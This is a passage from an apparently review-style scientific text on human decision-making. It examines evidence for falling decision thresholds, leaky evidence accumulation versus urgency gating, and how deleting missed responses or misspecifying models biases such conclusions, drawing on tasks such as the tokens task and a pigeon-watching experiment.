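The choice of curve matters to Hawkins's result because a curve of the wrong shape can hide a real fall in the threshold. In their main comparison, he and his colleagues let the starting and final heights of the Weibull curve vary but fixed its shape. Bornstein and Shvartsman object that theory does not predict a single shape. Frazier and Yu's best thresholds stay high and then bend downwards, while those of Drugowitsch and colleagues drop early and then level off. Hawkins's group let the shape vary in a second analysis, but Bornstein and Shvartsman note that the group did not report the results.

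The same commentators question the penalty for extra parameters. Nobody had used this curve for such data before, so some of its parameters may have increased the penalty without improving the fit. Any bias from the curve or the penalty would have favored the fixed threshold.

When the threshold's shape is free to vary, its parameters can trade off against non-decision time. Suppose the threshold falls exponentially, dropping to 37% of its starting height after one second. If a researcher overestimates non-decision time by 0.1 seconds, every decision appears to have ended 0.1 seconds sooner than it did. An estimated starting height about 10% too low then gives almost the same threshold at every observed response. A fixed threshold does not have this problem because its height does not depend on when the decision ended.

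### Missing responses

Many experiments set a response deadline, and researchers usually delete the trials in which people miss it. *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation* (Leng, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting these trials can make a fixed threshold appear to fall.

A deadline removes the slowest responses, and a falling threshold would also make slow responses scarce. In the running example, with a drift rate and threshold of 1, a deadline at two units of time would remove 4.4% of decisions. If the analyst deletes them, the remaining data look like they came from someone who never takes longer than two units.

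Leng and colleagues simulated sets of 1,000 decisions with a fixed threshold and a deadline of 1.25 seconds, then fitted a model whose threshold could fall in a straight line. When about 1% of responses were missing, the fits did not strongly support a falling threshold. At about 5%, the estimated slope was clearly different from zero. Models with a constant threshold also gave wrong estimates, with thresholds too low and, as more responses went missing, drift rates too high.

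Deleting missed trials can make the threshold appear to fall when it doesn't. When the threshold really did fall, deleting them made the estimated fall too steep. With a Weibull curve, the fitted thresholds dropped nearly to zero much too early and looked much the same whatever the true timing of the fall. In a simulated experiment where the threshold fell faster in one condition than in the other, the analysis greatly underestimated the difference, so deleting missed trials can also conceal the effect of telling people to hurry.

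Their remedy is to count each missed deadline as an observation. The analyst does not know what the person would have answered, but does know that no decision had come by the deadline. The fit should therefore maximize

Σ log f(response time, choice) + N log P(no answer by the deadline)

where f is the probability density that the model gives to each observed response, and N is the number of missed trials. The second term penalizes a steeply falling threshold, which would have left almost no trials unanswered. The probability in that term is slow to calculate for many models, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. With the term included, the fits recovered the fixed threshold. They also recovered the proportion of trials on which the simulated person had simply stopped paying attention, which was 1% in some tests and 5% in others.

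The simulations held drift rate, starting point and non-decision time constant across trials, so they do not show how many published results are wrong. But the bias favors a falling threshold, so it weakens evidence for one from tasks with deadlines, where theory most strongly predicts it, and leaves intact the results of experiments in which a fixed threshold won. Deleting slow responses as lapses of attention should have a similar effect, since it removes the same part of the distribution.

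### Apparent control over the threshold

Fitting the wrong model can also make people seem to adjust their threshold deliberately. Eliana Vassena and her colleagues had 22 people choose between two pairs of pictures within 750 milliseconds. The participants had learned beforehand how much money each picture was worth, and they received the value of one picture from the pair they chose. The researchers fitted separate thresholds to easy and hard choices and found that the thresholds were lower for hard choices. They concluded that people deliberately lower their threshold on hard choices to make sure they answer in time.

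The explanation has a logical problem, since a person must compare the options' values before knowing that they are close enough to make the choice hard. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found the same difference in thresholds, but the model that produced this difference predicted a longer tail of slow responses than the data contained.

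A threshold that falls during each decision could explain why estimated thresholds are lower for hard choices than for easy ones. Hard choices take longer, so they end when the threshold is lower. If a researcher fits one constant threshold to easy choices and another to hard ones, the second will be lower, even though the person used the same falling threshold for both and never needed to know which choices were hard. Features of the task could also account for some of the difference.

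The reanalysis also fitted a model in which each option has its own running total of evidence, which leaks over time and suppresses the other option's total. The threshold in this model still fell with time, but it did not need to be adjusted to the difficulty of the choice. In a deliberately cautious comparison, the model beat the best diffusion model by 104 points on a version of the Bayesian information criterion, where a lead of 10 counts as very strong evidence. The results are therefore evidence against people choosing a threshold to suit each pair of options, but people may still become impatient under a tight deadline.

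### Checking a method on simulated data

Researchers can test their methods with a parameter-recovery check. They simulate decisions with known settings, fit the model that generated them, and see whether the estimates match those settings. If simulated people whose thresholds fall at very different speeds all get similar estimates, a real person's estimate is weak evidence of how fast their threshold falls.

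Studies have had mixed results recovering the parameters of models with falling thresholds. Voskuilen and colleagues found the parameters hard to recover. Ritz and colleagues simulated 40 data sets from their best-fitting model, in which the threshold fell in a straight line, and got estimates close to the true values. Leng and colleagues could not fully recover the three parameters of a Weibull threshold, even after accounting for missed deadlines, but they recovered the overall curve much better. Different combinations of parameters can produce nearly the same curve, so it is safer to interpret the curve than the individual parameters.

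A model-recovery check tests whether a method for comparing models can identify the correct one. Researchers simulate data from a fixed threshold and from a falling one, fit both models to each data set, and count how often the model that generated the data scores better. When Ritz and colleagues did this, they found that their procedure favoured falling thresholds, which could score better even on data from a fixed threshold. They might have mistaken this bias for evidence of a falling threshold if they had relied on the scores alone. But the falling threshold's advantage in the real data was about ten times as large as any the bias produced, so their conclusion still held.

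Their procedure penalized complexity differently from Hawkins's comparison, which Bornstein and Shvartsman suspected was biased towards fixed thresholds. Two groups could therefore analyze the same responses, follow standard practice and reach opposite conclusions. Voskuilen and colleagues' cross-fitting method avoids much of this problem because it measures the bias for the particular data set being analyzed.

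None of these checks protects against leaving the right model off the list. If people keep a separate total for each option but a researcher simulates only diffusion models, the method can pass every recovery test and still indicate a falling threshold when there is none.

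## Whether early evidence is kept or forgotten

Urgency gating and accumulation can produce similar behavior when the evidence is steady, so proponents of each have tested them with evidence that changes during a decision. If the evidence favors the left for half a second and the right from then on, someone who accumulates it has to overcome the early evidence for the left. They should answer later and make more errors than someone who saw no early evidence. Someone who has forgotten the early evidence should perform as if they had never seen it.

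### The tokens task

Cisek, Puskas and El-Murr introduced urgency gating in 2009, together with an experiment of this kind called the tokens task. A circle in the middle of the screen holds 15 tokens, with an empty circle on either side. Every 200 milliseconds, one token jumps to the left or right circle. The person predicts which side will have more tokens once all 15 have jumped, and can answer at any time. The remaining tokens then jump, revealing whether the prediction was right.

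Each token is equally likely to go either way, so the experimenter can work out exactly how good a guess would be at any moment. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* gives the formula. With C tokens still in the middle and L on the left, the probability that the right side wins is

(C! / 2^C) Σ 1 / (k! (C − k)!), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of C and 7 − L

The sum counts the ways the remaining tokens could fall that leave the left side with seven or fewer. If the first three tokens all go right, the right side has an 81% chance of winning. If the next three go left, the chance returns to 50%.

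Cisek's group compared two kinds of trial hidden among the others. In "bias-for" trials, the early tokens favored the side that eventually won. In "bias-against" trials, they favored the losing side. In both, the next few tokens cancelled the early lead, and the trials then continued in the same way. The researchers expected an accumulator to carry over the early lead and answer sooner in bias-for trials, but people took equally long in both. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, a 2014 review, interprets this to mean that the accumulation models in the comparison were not leaky enough.

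Winkel, Keuken and colleagues (2014), in *Early evidence affects later decisions*, object that the tokens stay on the screen after they jump, so the display already shows the running total. If three tokens go right and then three go left, the right side's lead after each jump is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding up the jumps gives zero, with no trace of the early lead, while adding up the leads gives nine. Cisek's group fed the lead into both models, so the accumulator that failed was one that counted the first token again at every step.

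An accumulator that counts each token once makes the same prediction as urgency gating, so the experiment cannot show whether people forget early evidence. It does support Cisek's argument that people should not keep accumulating evidence from a display that shows nothing new.

The tokens task provides better evidence for a falling threshold. Cisek reports that two monkeys trained on it accepted a lower probability of success the longer they took. The experimenters could calculate that probability from the tokens on the screen, without fitting a model. Winkel and colleagues grant that a falling threshold may be needed to explain why people in the original experiment also stopped at different levels of evidence.

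### A brief burst of early motion

Winkel and colleagues ran their own test with moving dots, which leave no visible total. They analyzed data from 19 people, who each did 1,000 trials. On most trials, the first 200 milliseconds contained a burst of motion lasting 67 or 117 milliseconds, followed by random movement. The main motion then began, in the same direction as the burst or the opposite one. Nobody had told the participants that the motion might change, and only seven said afterwards that they had noticed.

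| Early motion | Errors | Mean response time, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 117 ms, opposite direction | 19% | 1,231 ms |
| 67 ms, opposite direction | 17% | 1,228 ms |
| None | 16% | 1,220 ms |
| 67 ms, same direction | 12% | 1,184 ms |
| 117 ms, same direction | 12% | 1,187 ms |
| 200 ms, same direction | 9% | 1,156 ms |

The early burst of motion affected answers given about a second later, as expected if people accumulate evidence. In other trials no motion followed the burst, and people still favoured its direction, choosing it 57% of the time after the longer burst.

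The diffusion model's predictions of average response times were off by about 15 milliseconds, compared with 23 for urgency gating. But Winkel and colleagues used a version of urgency gating with no smoothing, in which evidence disappears at once unless it triggers a response. Carland, Thura and Cisek replied in 2015 that the smoothed version can explain the results, because some early evidence remains when people decide quickly. Evans and colleagues accept this and call Winkel's finding inconclusive.

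The response times make the reply less convincing. In the trials with no later motion, the longer burst produced about seven extra correct answers per hundred. If the burst changed what people answered but not when, and these extra answers came at around 600 milliseconds, the average time for correct answers should have dropped by more than 80 milliseconds, but it dropped by 26. So the extra correct answers probably were not confined to the quickest responses, although the differences in response time on these trials were small enough to be due to chance.

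### Can steady evidence separate the models after all?

In 2015 Hawkins, Wagenmakers and colleagues disputed the claim that the models are equivalent when evidence is steady. The proof of equivalence leaves out noise. With noise included, the average still rises as vt in both models, but the spread around it grows with the square root of time in a running total and in proportion to time in urgency gating, where a growing signal multiplies noise that never averages out. With a time constant of 167 milliseconds and the noise level used earlier, the standard deviation after two seconds is about 1.4 for the running total and 3.5 for the urgency-gating signal.

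The two models therefore predict response-time distributions of different shapes, and Hawkins and colleagues could tell them apart in simulated experiments with steady evidence. They also fitted both models to two real data sets, and a different model fitted better in each. According to Evans and colleagues, such comparisons favor the diffusion model for people and perhaps the other model for monkeys.

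Thura answered that only tasks with changing evidence can conclusively distinguish the diffusion model from urgency gating. Cisek adds an argument from simplicity. If the diffusion model fits steady tasks slightly better and urgency gating fits changing ones much better, using each where it fits best would require the parameters of both models and a mechanism for switching between them, while urgency gating alone might account for all the data. This argument holds only if urgency gating fits the steady tasks acceptably, which Hawkins's group disputes.

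Later work with monkeys supports Thura's practical point. *Laminar differences in decision-related neural activity in dorsal premotor cortex* fitted both models to monkeys' judgments of unchanging checkerboards. A version of urgency gating with an adjustable starting level fitted best, but no model fully described the behavior. The researchers concluded that statistical fitting alone can hardly distinguish the models at present, so experimenters have to manipulate the stimulus. Hawkins's group was right that the models differ under steady evidence, but the difference lies in the shape of the noise, and any other misspecification that changes the shape of the response-time distribution can hide it.

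### Early evidence in slow decisions

If evidence leaks away, a brief pulse of motion should matter less when people take longer to decide. Cisek describes an experiment he ran with Carland and others to test this. People judged very weak motion, at 3% coherence, with brief pulses of stronger motion 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds after the start. To slow them down without changing the instructions, the researchers mixed in trials on which the motion could become stronger if participants waited. This slowed 42 of the 44 participants.

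One participant's results matched urgency gating closely. When this person answered quickly, the pulses at 100 and 200 milliseconds affected their responses and the one at 400 did not. Both models predict this, since a late pulse may arrive after the decision. When the participant slowed down, only the 400-millisecond pulse had an effect. Among faster participants as a group, the 100-millisecond pulse had no detectable effect once they slowed down, but the 200-millisecond pulse still did. Slower participants showed no effect of any pulse in either condition. Cisek infers that evidence fades with a time constant of 100 to 250 milliseconds, and says that no setting of the diffusion model can explain the pattern.

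A higher threshold could explain part of the pattern even if people remember all the evidence. When the remaining evidence is balanced, a pulse that adds δ to the running total raises the share of answers in its direction by δ/2b, where b is the threshold. Doubling b to be more careful therefore halves the effect and makes it easier to miss. A higher threshold cannot explain why a late pulse would work when an early one did not. People may also have learned to start paying attention later, because the good evidence came later on some trials. They would then have missed the early pulse rather than forgotten it.

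Evans and colleagues slowed people down by a different method. The 65 people whose data they kept judged whether dots were moving towards the top left or top right. Each trial opened with a pulse of motion that rose to 15% coherence and died away within about half a second. Motion then built up again towards 40%, at one of four speeds, or never returned. The slower it built up, the longer people took. The later motion determined the right answer, and the pulse agreed with it on half the trials, so people would have done best to ignore the pulse.

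Answers were faster and more accurate when the early motion pulse agreed with the later motion, and this advantage was about the same however slowly the later motion built up. The data favored a constant advantage over a changing one by 19 to 1 for response time and 39 to 1 for accuracy, which looks like strong support for perfect memory of the pulse.

A second analysis seemed to show the opposite, that the evidence leaked away. When the researchers sorted trials by response time, the pulse's effect on accuracy shrank as responses got slower and disappeared at around two seconds.

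They then simulated both models with the settings that fitted best, and neither test worked as intended. Simulated urgency gating also showed no change in the pulse's effect as the later motion slowed down, and the diffusion model also showed a shrinking effect among slow responses. Evans and colleagues link the second result to differences in drift rate between trials, but it can happen even without them. If a pulse moves the running total to 0.2, with thresholds at plus and minus 1 and no further evidence, 60% of answers agree with the pulse overall. They are not evenly spread over time:

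| Decision time | Answers that agree with the pulse |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |

Even though the simulated person forgets no evidence, the early pulse has little effect on slow responses, because decisions that take a long time are mostly ones in which noise happened to cancel the pulse. A weaker effect of early evidence on slower responses therefore does not prove that evidence leaks away over time.

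The full fits favoured the diffusion model more clearly. On trials with later motion, it underestimated the typical response time for correct answers by 27 milliseconds and accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Urgency gating with a time constant of 100 milliseconds was off by 445 milliseconds and 16 points. When the researchers let the time constant vary, the estimates differed widely between people and averaged 4.1 seconds, at which 78% of the evidence remains after one second. Even with a variable time constant, urgency gating fitted worse overall, though it did as well or better on trials where the motion never returned.

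This is strong evidence against the original combination of rapid forgetting and urgency that starts at zero, but weaker evidence about forgetting alone, because some of the misfit came from the way urgency multiplied the noise. Fitting a model with the wrong urgency signal may also produce a long memory estimate that compensates for the error.

### Models that allow both

Jennifer Trueblood, William Holmes and their colleagues avoided making people choose between the two packages. Their model keeps the filter from urgency gating but lets urgency start above zero:

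u(t) = a + mt

With a = 0, as in the version Evans and colleagues tested, urgency doubles between half a second and one second. With a and m both equal to 1, it rises by only a third over the same period. With m = 0, it stays constant, and if there is also no leak, the model is the ordinary diffusion model. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt and Australian researchers collaborate to solve decades-long debate about decision making* (2020), Trueblood describes the result as "a continuum that spans both".

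Before fitting the model to human data, the researchers tested it on simulated data. They could recover its settings when the evidence changed during a trial but not when it stayed constant, which supports Thura's point. They then ran four experiments in which the strength or direction of the motion changed. The time constant of the leak was estimated at about 200 to 250 milliseconds, and growing urgency and accumulation contributed about equally.

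Trueblood and Holmes's group also found that early motion changes how people perceive later motion, an effect that earlier comparisons had left out. If rightward motion looks stronger to someone who has just seen leftward motion, they will shift towards the right more readily, and a model without this effect would make it look as if they had forgotten the leftward motion. The group included the effect in their model and still found a leak.

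The compromise is mostly about urgency, and the university's headline was premature. The time constant is within the range that Cisek proposed but nearly twenty times shorter than the 4.1 seconds in the earlier study, even though Nathan Evans was an author of both studies. The two models treated starting urgency and the perception of change differently, so the large gap suggests that an estimate of memory depends heavily on the rest of the model.

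Smith and Ratcliff have since confirmed mathematically that an urgency-gating model can be converted into a leaky diffusion model with a falling threshold, and vice versa. The debate over early evidence is therefore about how large the leak is.

### Tokens that disappear

Ferrucci, Genovesio and Marcos (2021), in *The importance of urgency in decision making based on dynamic information*, returned to the tokens task to address Winkel's objection. Fifteen people did the original version and another in which each token vanished soon after it jumped, so they had to remember the count. When the tokens vanished, people decided after 1.21 seconds on average instead of 1.47, and were right 68% of the time instead of 73%.

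When the tokens stayed, decision times in bias-for and bias-against trials were again nearly equal, at 1.85 and 1.81 seconds. When the tokens vanished, people decided faster in bias-against trials, taking 1.65 seconds compared with 1.83 in bias-for trials. If early tokens had a lasting effect on the decision, one would expect bias-against trials to be slower.

A leaky memory explains the reversal. Suppose each new token jump reduces the remembered weight of all earlier jumps by 10%. After three tokens jump to the losing side and then three to the winning side, the remembered weights are about 2.0 and 2.7. The actual count is tied, but the person already leans towards the winning side and needs less new evidence to decide.

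The researchers fitted both models to these data, adding a memory component that stored the vanished tokens and could leak. With the leak, the urgency-gating model matched average response times to within 1 millisecond for correct answers and 26 milliseconds for errors. The accumulation model was off by 72 milliseconds for correct answers and 115 for errors, and it did not reproduce the reversal.

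But Winkel's objection still applies to the model comparison. The memory component already keeps a count of the tokens, and the accumulation model adds up that count again at every moment. The winning model combines a leaky running count with growing urgency, which a defender of accumulation could reasonably call leaky accumulation to a falling threshold. The experiment is good evidence that people lose some early tokens when they have to rely on memory, and that their urgency grows, but it does not show that they can decide without keeping a running total.

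### How a person can seem to accumulate evidence

Behavior that suggests a long memory for evidence can also be misleading. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine and colleagues (2020) simulated two strategies that do not add up evidence over time. In extrema detection, the person waits for a single piece of evidence strong enough to decide on and ignores the rest. In the snapshot strategy, the person answers from one randomly chosen moment of the display.

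Suppose someone using extrema detection takes 20 samples a second, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and responds as soon as one goes beyond plus or minus 2.5. If the samples average 0.5 in the right direction, the person is right 94% of the time and takes 2.1 seconds on average. If they average 0.1, the person is right 64% of the time and takes 3.9 seconds. Harder displays make extreme samples in the right direction rarer, so answers are slower and less accurate, as in the diffusion model.

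Both strategies can also seem to use evidence from the whole display. Stine and colleagues simulated 30,000 trials of a one-second display and added a brief pulse to each at a random time. Averaged over all trials, early and late pulses had about the same influence on choices under both strategies, as they would with perfect accumulation. In the snapshot strategy, each choice depends on one moment, but the moment differs between trials. In extrema detection, a decisive sample is so rare that it is almost as likely to come late as early, and the many trials without one end in a guess.

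Even an improvement in accuracy with longer viewing doesn't show that people add up evidence. Adding up evidence improves accuracy because the noise averages out, but someone waiting for one decisive sample also improves, because they are less likely to run out of time and have to guess. The improvement simulated for this second strategy was close enough to the accumulation model's predictions that a researcher who fitted only that model could easily have accepted it.

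These strategies waste most of the evidence, so they can match an accumulator only if each sample is more reliable. To equal the average of 20 samples, a single sample needs a signal 4.5 times as strong relative to its noise. Researchers usually cannot measure that reliability directly and instead estimate it by fitting the model, which allows the wasteful strategies to fit the data about as well as accumulation. Stine and colleagues then designed a motion task that distinguishes the strategies. They ruled out at least one of the two alternatives for every participant, and confirmed prolonged accumulation in all but one. This is good evidence that people can retain information for longer than the shortest proposed leaks would allow, at least when the task rewards it. The exception is a reason to analyze participants individually, since an average could hide a minority who do not accumulate.

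### What a decisive test would need

The experiments largely rule out both extremes. People do not instantly lose all evidence that fails to trigger a response, and they do not keep adding up a count that is still visible to them. Estimates of the time constant for forgetting range from a tenth of a second to several seconds. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in forgetting, because the tasks differ in how often the evidence changes, and people who expect it to change have good reason to forget faster.

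A better test would show each piece of evidence briefly and then remove it, so that only memory could preserve it, and would vary the delay between an early piece and the decision over a range of several seconds. After a one-second delay, 0.7% of the evidence would remain with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, compared with 78% with a time constant of 4 seconds. No reasonable choice of urgency signal should be able to obscure a difference that large. To control the delay, the experimenter would have to decide when people answer on some trials, because letting people choose when to answer produces the misleading selection of slow decisions described above.

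The early evidence should also be useful. In Evans's experiment it wasn't useful, so a participant who gave it little weight might have been sensible rather than forgetful. The experimenter would have to check that people were attending from the start, and measure separately how reliable each sample is to them. The fitted models should include an accumulator that counts each item once, with leak and urgency free to vary independently. Without it, researchers could still dispute what the rejected model was adding up, even after an experiment with vanishing tokens.

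## Whether the threshold changes with the task

Fixed thresholds fit some experiments and falling ones fit others, perhaps because people don't follow a single rule. On this view, people set the threshold to suit the penalties and evidence they expect, so it may stay flat, fall or rise depending on the task.

This view is hard to disprove if researchers infer the penalty for deliberating longer from the behavior, as Drugowitsch and colleagues did. A fairer test is to change that penalty or the evidence and predict which way the threshold should move. Two recent experiments did this. One used hidden deadlines to make slow decisions riskier. The other displayed the accumulated evidence on the screen, so the researchers could measure the threshold directly.

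### Hidden deadlines

Kira and colleagues had four people judge the direction of moving dots, with motion strengths from 0 to 51.2%. They earned a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. After each trial, the screen showed the person's total and their recent points per minute, which they were supposed to make as high as possible. They practiced until their speed and earnings were stable. The last ten practice sessions, with more than 2,000 trials per person, served as the baseline.

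For the next 20 sessions, a random half of the trials had a deadline. If the person had not answered by then, the trial stopped and they neither gained nor lost points, just as when they blinked or looked away. The deadlines varied from trial to trial, and each person's average was between 1.05 and 1.85 seconds. The researchers chose them to cancel about 10% of trials if people kept responding as before. The final ten sessions had no deadlines. Nobody told the participants about any of these changes.

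The participants sped up so much that the deadlines cancelled fewer than 5% of trials. On trials without a deadline, response times fell by 34% at zero motion strength and by 8.6% at the highest strength. Accuracy also fell, but so little that the drop was statistically clear only when the researchers pooled the data from all four participants.

Because people could not tell which trials had a deadline, the researchers could restrict their analysis to trials without one. This gave them a complete set of response times, including the slow ones, and avoided the bias that Leng and colleagues found when analysts delete missed responses.

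A lower threshold would explain why the speed-up was greatest for weak motion. With the average settings from Palmer's experiment, lowering a fixed threshold from 0.71 to 0.5 shortens the response time by 30% at zero motion strength and by 5% at the highest, because decisions about strong motion are already so short that most of the response time is non-decision time. Since a fixed threshold can produce this pattern, the pattern does not show that the threshold fell more steeply during each decision.

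### Recovering a threshold of any shape

Kira and colleagues worked out the threshold's shape from the response times instead of choosing a curve in advance. Their method alternates between two steps, "propagate" and "match".

The method starts with guesses for the drift rate per unit of motion strength and the average non-decision time. Subtracting the non-decision time from each response time gives an estimate of how long the decision took. At time zero, the accumulated evidence x is zero on every trial. The propagate step calculates how x spreads over the next half millisecond, separately for each motion strength. The match step then finds the threshold that would end the share of decisions estimated to end at that moment. The method removes those decisions and repeats both steps until none are left.

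For example, suppose there is no drift and a single coarse time step lasts a quarter of a unit. At the end of the step, x is spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 10% of decisions ended in that time, the thresholds must be at about ±0.82, because 5% of the spread lies beyond each. If 20% ended, they must be at about ±0.64. A higher threshold always ends fewer decisions, so only one height fits at each step.

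This gives a threshold for one guess at the drift rate and non-decision time. The researchers then calculated how probable the person's choices and response times were under that guess, and searched for the guess that made them most probable. Kira's method estimates the drift rate from the data, helped by trials with strong motion, whereas the earlier method by Zhang and colleagues worked only when the drift rate was already known.

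The researchers tested the method on simulated decisions with a fixed threshold, one that fell exponentially and one that rose and fell in waves. It recovered all three shapes. With the wavy threshold, it still worked with 200 trials per motion strength, about as many as they had for each person in each phase.

The model has only three adjustable parameters, but it is still flexible because the threshold can bend to match the overall distribution of response times. A good match to that distribution is therefore almost guaranteed. A single threshold also explained the response times and accuracy at each motion strength well, which is the real test of the model.

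The method also assumes that the drift rate is the same on every trial with the same motion strength. As with Zhang's method, varying drift rates could therefore look like a falling threshold. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they were based on the same assumption.

### How the four thresholds changed

The recovered thresholds fell with time in all four people, and they were lower and fell more steeply after the deadlines began. When the researchers changed one part of the baseline model at a time, the new threshold accounted for almost all of the speed-up, and the drift rate and non-decision time for little. Greater attention would be a poor explanation because, when there is no motion, noise alone carries x to a threshold, so reducing the noise would have made those decisions slower.

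Three of the four people adjusted quickly, speeding up by 15 to 40% during the first session with deadlines, when they had only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. Three also answered faster immediately after a cancellation, and response times lengthened again over a run of trials without one. After the deadlines stopped, three people slowed down, though not all the way to their original speed. Practice alone would not explain this slowing.

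A dozen cancellations is very little information to learn a new threshold from. Kira and colleagues suggest that each person rescaled a threshold they already had. The researchers stretched or shrank each person's baseline threshold in height and time, then checked how well it explained everyone's behavior under deadlines. Three of the four people's behavior was best explained by their own baseline threshold, and for the fourth, their own came second. The optimal thresholds were similar for all four, so the individual shapes probably reflect personal habits more than differences in what was best.

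The participants earned about 99% of the highest possible rate in both phases. This shows that their thresholds were sensible, but not that the thresholds had to fall. The researchers compared earnings with the best changing threshold but not with the best fixed one, which often earns nearly as much in other tasks. They also calculated that one of the four participants would have lost nothing by keeping the old threshold after the deadlines began.

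There is strong evidence that people lowered their thresholds after the deadlines began, but weaker evidence that the threshold fell during each decision. For trials of the same motion strength, slower answers were less accurate, and this decline was steeper after the deadlines began. The researchers take this as a sign of a falling threshold, but a fixed threshold can produce the same pattern if drift rates vary between trials. For example, if drift rates have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, a fixed threshold of 1 makes accuracy fall from 99.8% for the earliest answers to 95% after one unit of time. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it falls from 95% to 82%. Kira and colleagues did not fit a model with a fixed threshold and varying drift rates.

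Each of the four participants made thousands of decisions, which is enough to show what some people can do, but four people are too few to show how common it is. If only half of all people had falling thresholds, one in sixteen samples of four would consist entirely of such people. The researchers call their finding about individual shapes preliminary.

### A threshold that is visible on the screen

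Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, did not have to infer the threshold. Their participants watched a pigeon that started in the middle of the screen and wandered towards one of two piles of seeds. Every 200 milliseconds it took a random step, slightly biased towards the correct pile. Participants pressed a key when they thought they knew which pile it would reach.

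The pigeon's position is the running total of the evidence, so a person's threshold is the pigeon's distance from the middle when they decide. This is an expanded judgement task in which the computer adds up the evidence, so, like the original tokens task, it cannot show whether people forget early evidence. However, it measures much more directly when they stop.

Three groups of 60 people took part online. Each block allowed 600 steps, so waiting longer on one pigeon left fewer steps for the rest. The researchers estimated that people pressed the key one or two steps after deciding, and they measured the pigeon's position at the estimated moment of decision. Distances are fractions of the way from the middle of the screen to its edge.

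In the block that the researchers analyzed most closely, all the pigeons were equally hard to judge. A right answer earned one coin and a wrong one lost four. Among decisions that took more than two steps, the median slope of the threshold was −0.01 standard deviations per step. Over ten steps, or two seconds, the threshold would fall by only a tenth of its standard deviation across decisions. The decline was statistically detectable across the group. Most of the variation between decisions was probably measurement error, since simulated people with a fixed threshold showed about as much.

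Penalties for errors had a larger effect. When there was no penalty, people could do well by guessing quickly. When they lost four coins per error, they had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit, which required a lead of about 0.31 with these pigeons. As predicted, the typical person raised their threshold, by 0.08. In another block, people lost 30 steps per error but no coins. Earnings then depended little on the threshold, and people did not change it systematically. Those who had a high threshold in one block tended to have a high one in the others, much as Kira's participants kept their own styles.

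Reviewers for the journal *eLife* praise the direct measurement in their public review but question two assumptions behind it. The researchers corrected for a bias in short decisions by assuming that people answer the first time the pigeon reaches their threshold. If pigeons often went past that point and came back before the person answered, the final position would be a poor measure of the threshold. The program displayed every step, so the researchers could check this using the pigeons' paths. The reviewers also wanted a comparison with other stopping rules, such as one based on the last few trials.

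### Known and unknown difficulty

The same group also judged easier blocks, in which the pigeons' average step towards the correct pile was three times as large. In these blocks, a lead of about 0.10 is enough to be right 80% of the time. People used lower thresholds in the easy block than in the hard one, even among decisions of the same length. A single falling threshold could not explain this, because it would give the same threshold at the same decision time in both blocks, and a lower average threshold in the hard block, where decisions take longer.

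The same distance is stronger evidence when the pigeon is more reliable, so this adjustment does not mean that people accepted less certainty in the easy block.

In the second group, easy and hard pigeons appeared in random order without labels, and people now used about the same threshold for both. This fits Ritz and colleagues' doubts about thresholds chosen to suit each case, since people could not tell how hard a pigeon was until they had watched it for a while.

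Participants could still have used elapsed time as a clue to difficulty. In the researchers' simulations, someone who recognized the difficulty immediately would earn most by using a lower threshold for hard pigeons than for easy ones, because they could use the steps saved on more profitable pigeons. Someone who gradually realizes that a pigeon is probably hard should therefore lower their threshold. The participants barely did so, and their thresholds fell no faster when the difficulty was mixed than when it was constant.

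The reviewers correctly object that the pigeons' equal thresholds on easy and hard trials do not rule out a falling threshold, because both could fall in the same way. But the researchers also measured the threshold's slope in the mixed block and in a single-difficulty block, and both slopes were close to zero.

Kalburge and colleagues suggest that people settle for a threshold that is good enough, particularly when a better one would earn little more. The payment scheme may have encouraged this. The paper first describes the bonus as proportional to the coins earned, but according to its methods section, people received a dollar for each block in which they earned at least 80% of what an ideal player would. Under the second scheme, someone safely above 80% had no financial reason to improve.

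### Evidence that changes during a decision

If people adjust to what they expect, they should also be able to change their threshold in the middle of a decision. Nicholas Barendregt, Gold and their colleagues worked out the best way to do this in *Normative decision rules in changing environments*. Suppose the reward for a right answer will change at a known moment. If the reward starts very low and then jumps, the person should wait for the jump however strong the evidence is, as if the threshold were infinitely high. If it starts very high and then drops, the threshold should fall to zero just before the drop so the person answers in time. Between these extremes, the best threshold can both rise and fall within one decision. The team found five threshold patterns for changes in reward and three for changes in the quality of the evidence.

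They also applied the theory to the original tokens task, where the remaining tokens moved faster once a person had answered, so an early answer saved time. For most participants, a model with the best changing threshold fitted response times better than either a fixed threshold or urgency gating. But they used the same data to infer how much each person valued a right answer and disliked waiting.

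The pigeon experiment is a fairer test because the researchers set the rewards themselves. In the third group, the average step towards the correct pile doubled or halved partway through each trial. A timer on the screen counted down to the change, which came at about the person's usual response time.

When the evidence is about to improve, the best threshold generally rises at the change, because each further step becomes more informative. When the evidence is about to get worse, someone with a high threshold should lower it to avoid spending many steps on weak evidence, while someone with a very low threshold would gain by raising it slightly. The researchers therefore calculated how changing each person's threshold would affect their earnings.

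People tended to change their thresholds in the direction predicted to benefit them. The correlation between the actual change and the predicted benefit was 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse. Both correlations are weak, and the reviewers point out that the individual estimates are noisy and have no error bars. The correlations may also be partly artificial, because both quantities depend on the same estimate of the person's early threshold. If that estimate is too low, raising the threshold will appear beneficial, and the later estimate will probably be higher.

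A simpler comparison avoids this problem. After the change, people had higher thresholds when the evidence had improved than when it had got worse. In blocks without a change, thresholds for late decisions did not differ between good and poor evidence. Starting thresholds were similar whether or not a change was coming, so people seem to have adjusted them during the decision. The reviewers know of no earlier confirmation of the prediction. The result is good evidence that thresholds can move within a decision, at least when a countdown signals when to move them.

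### Why the results differ

Thresholds clearly fell in Kira's participants but were nearly flat in Kalburge's. The tasks differed in so many ways that the two studies alone cannot explain why. An earlier expanded judgement experiment in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* helps narrow the possibilities. Its 24 participants watched arrows that pointed up or down and predicted which of two paths held a reward. A new arrow appeared every 200 milliseconds and soon vanished. In easy games, 70% of the arrows pointed to the correct path. In mixed games, half the trials were like this, and in the other half the arrows were uninformative.

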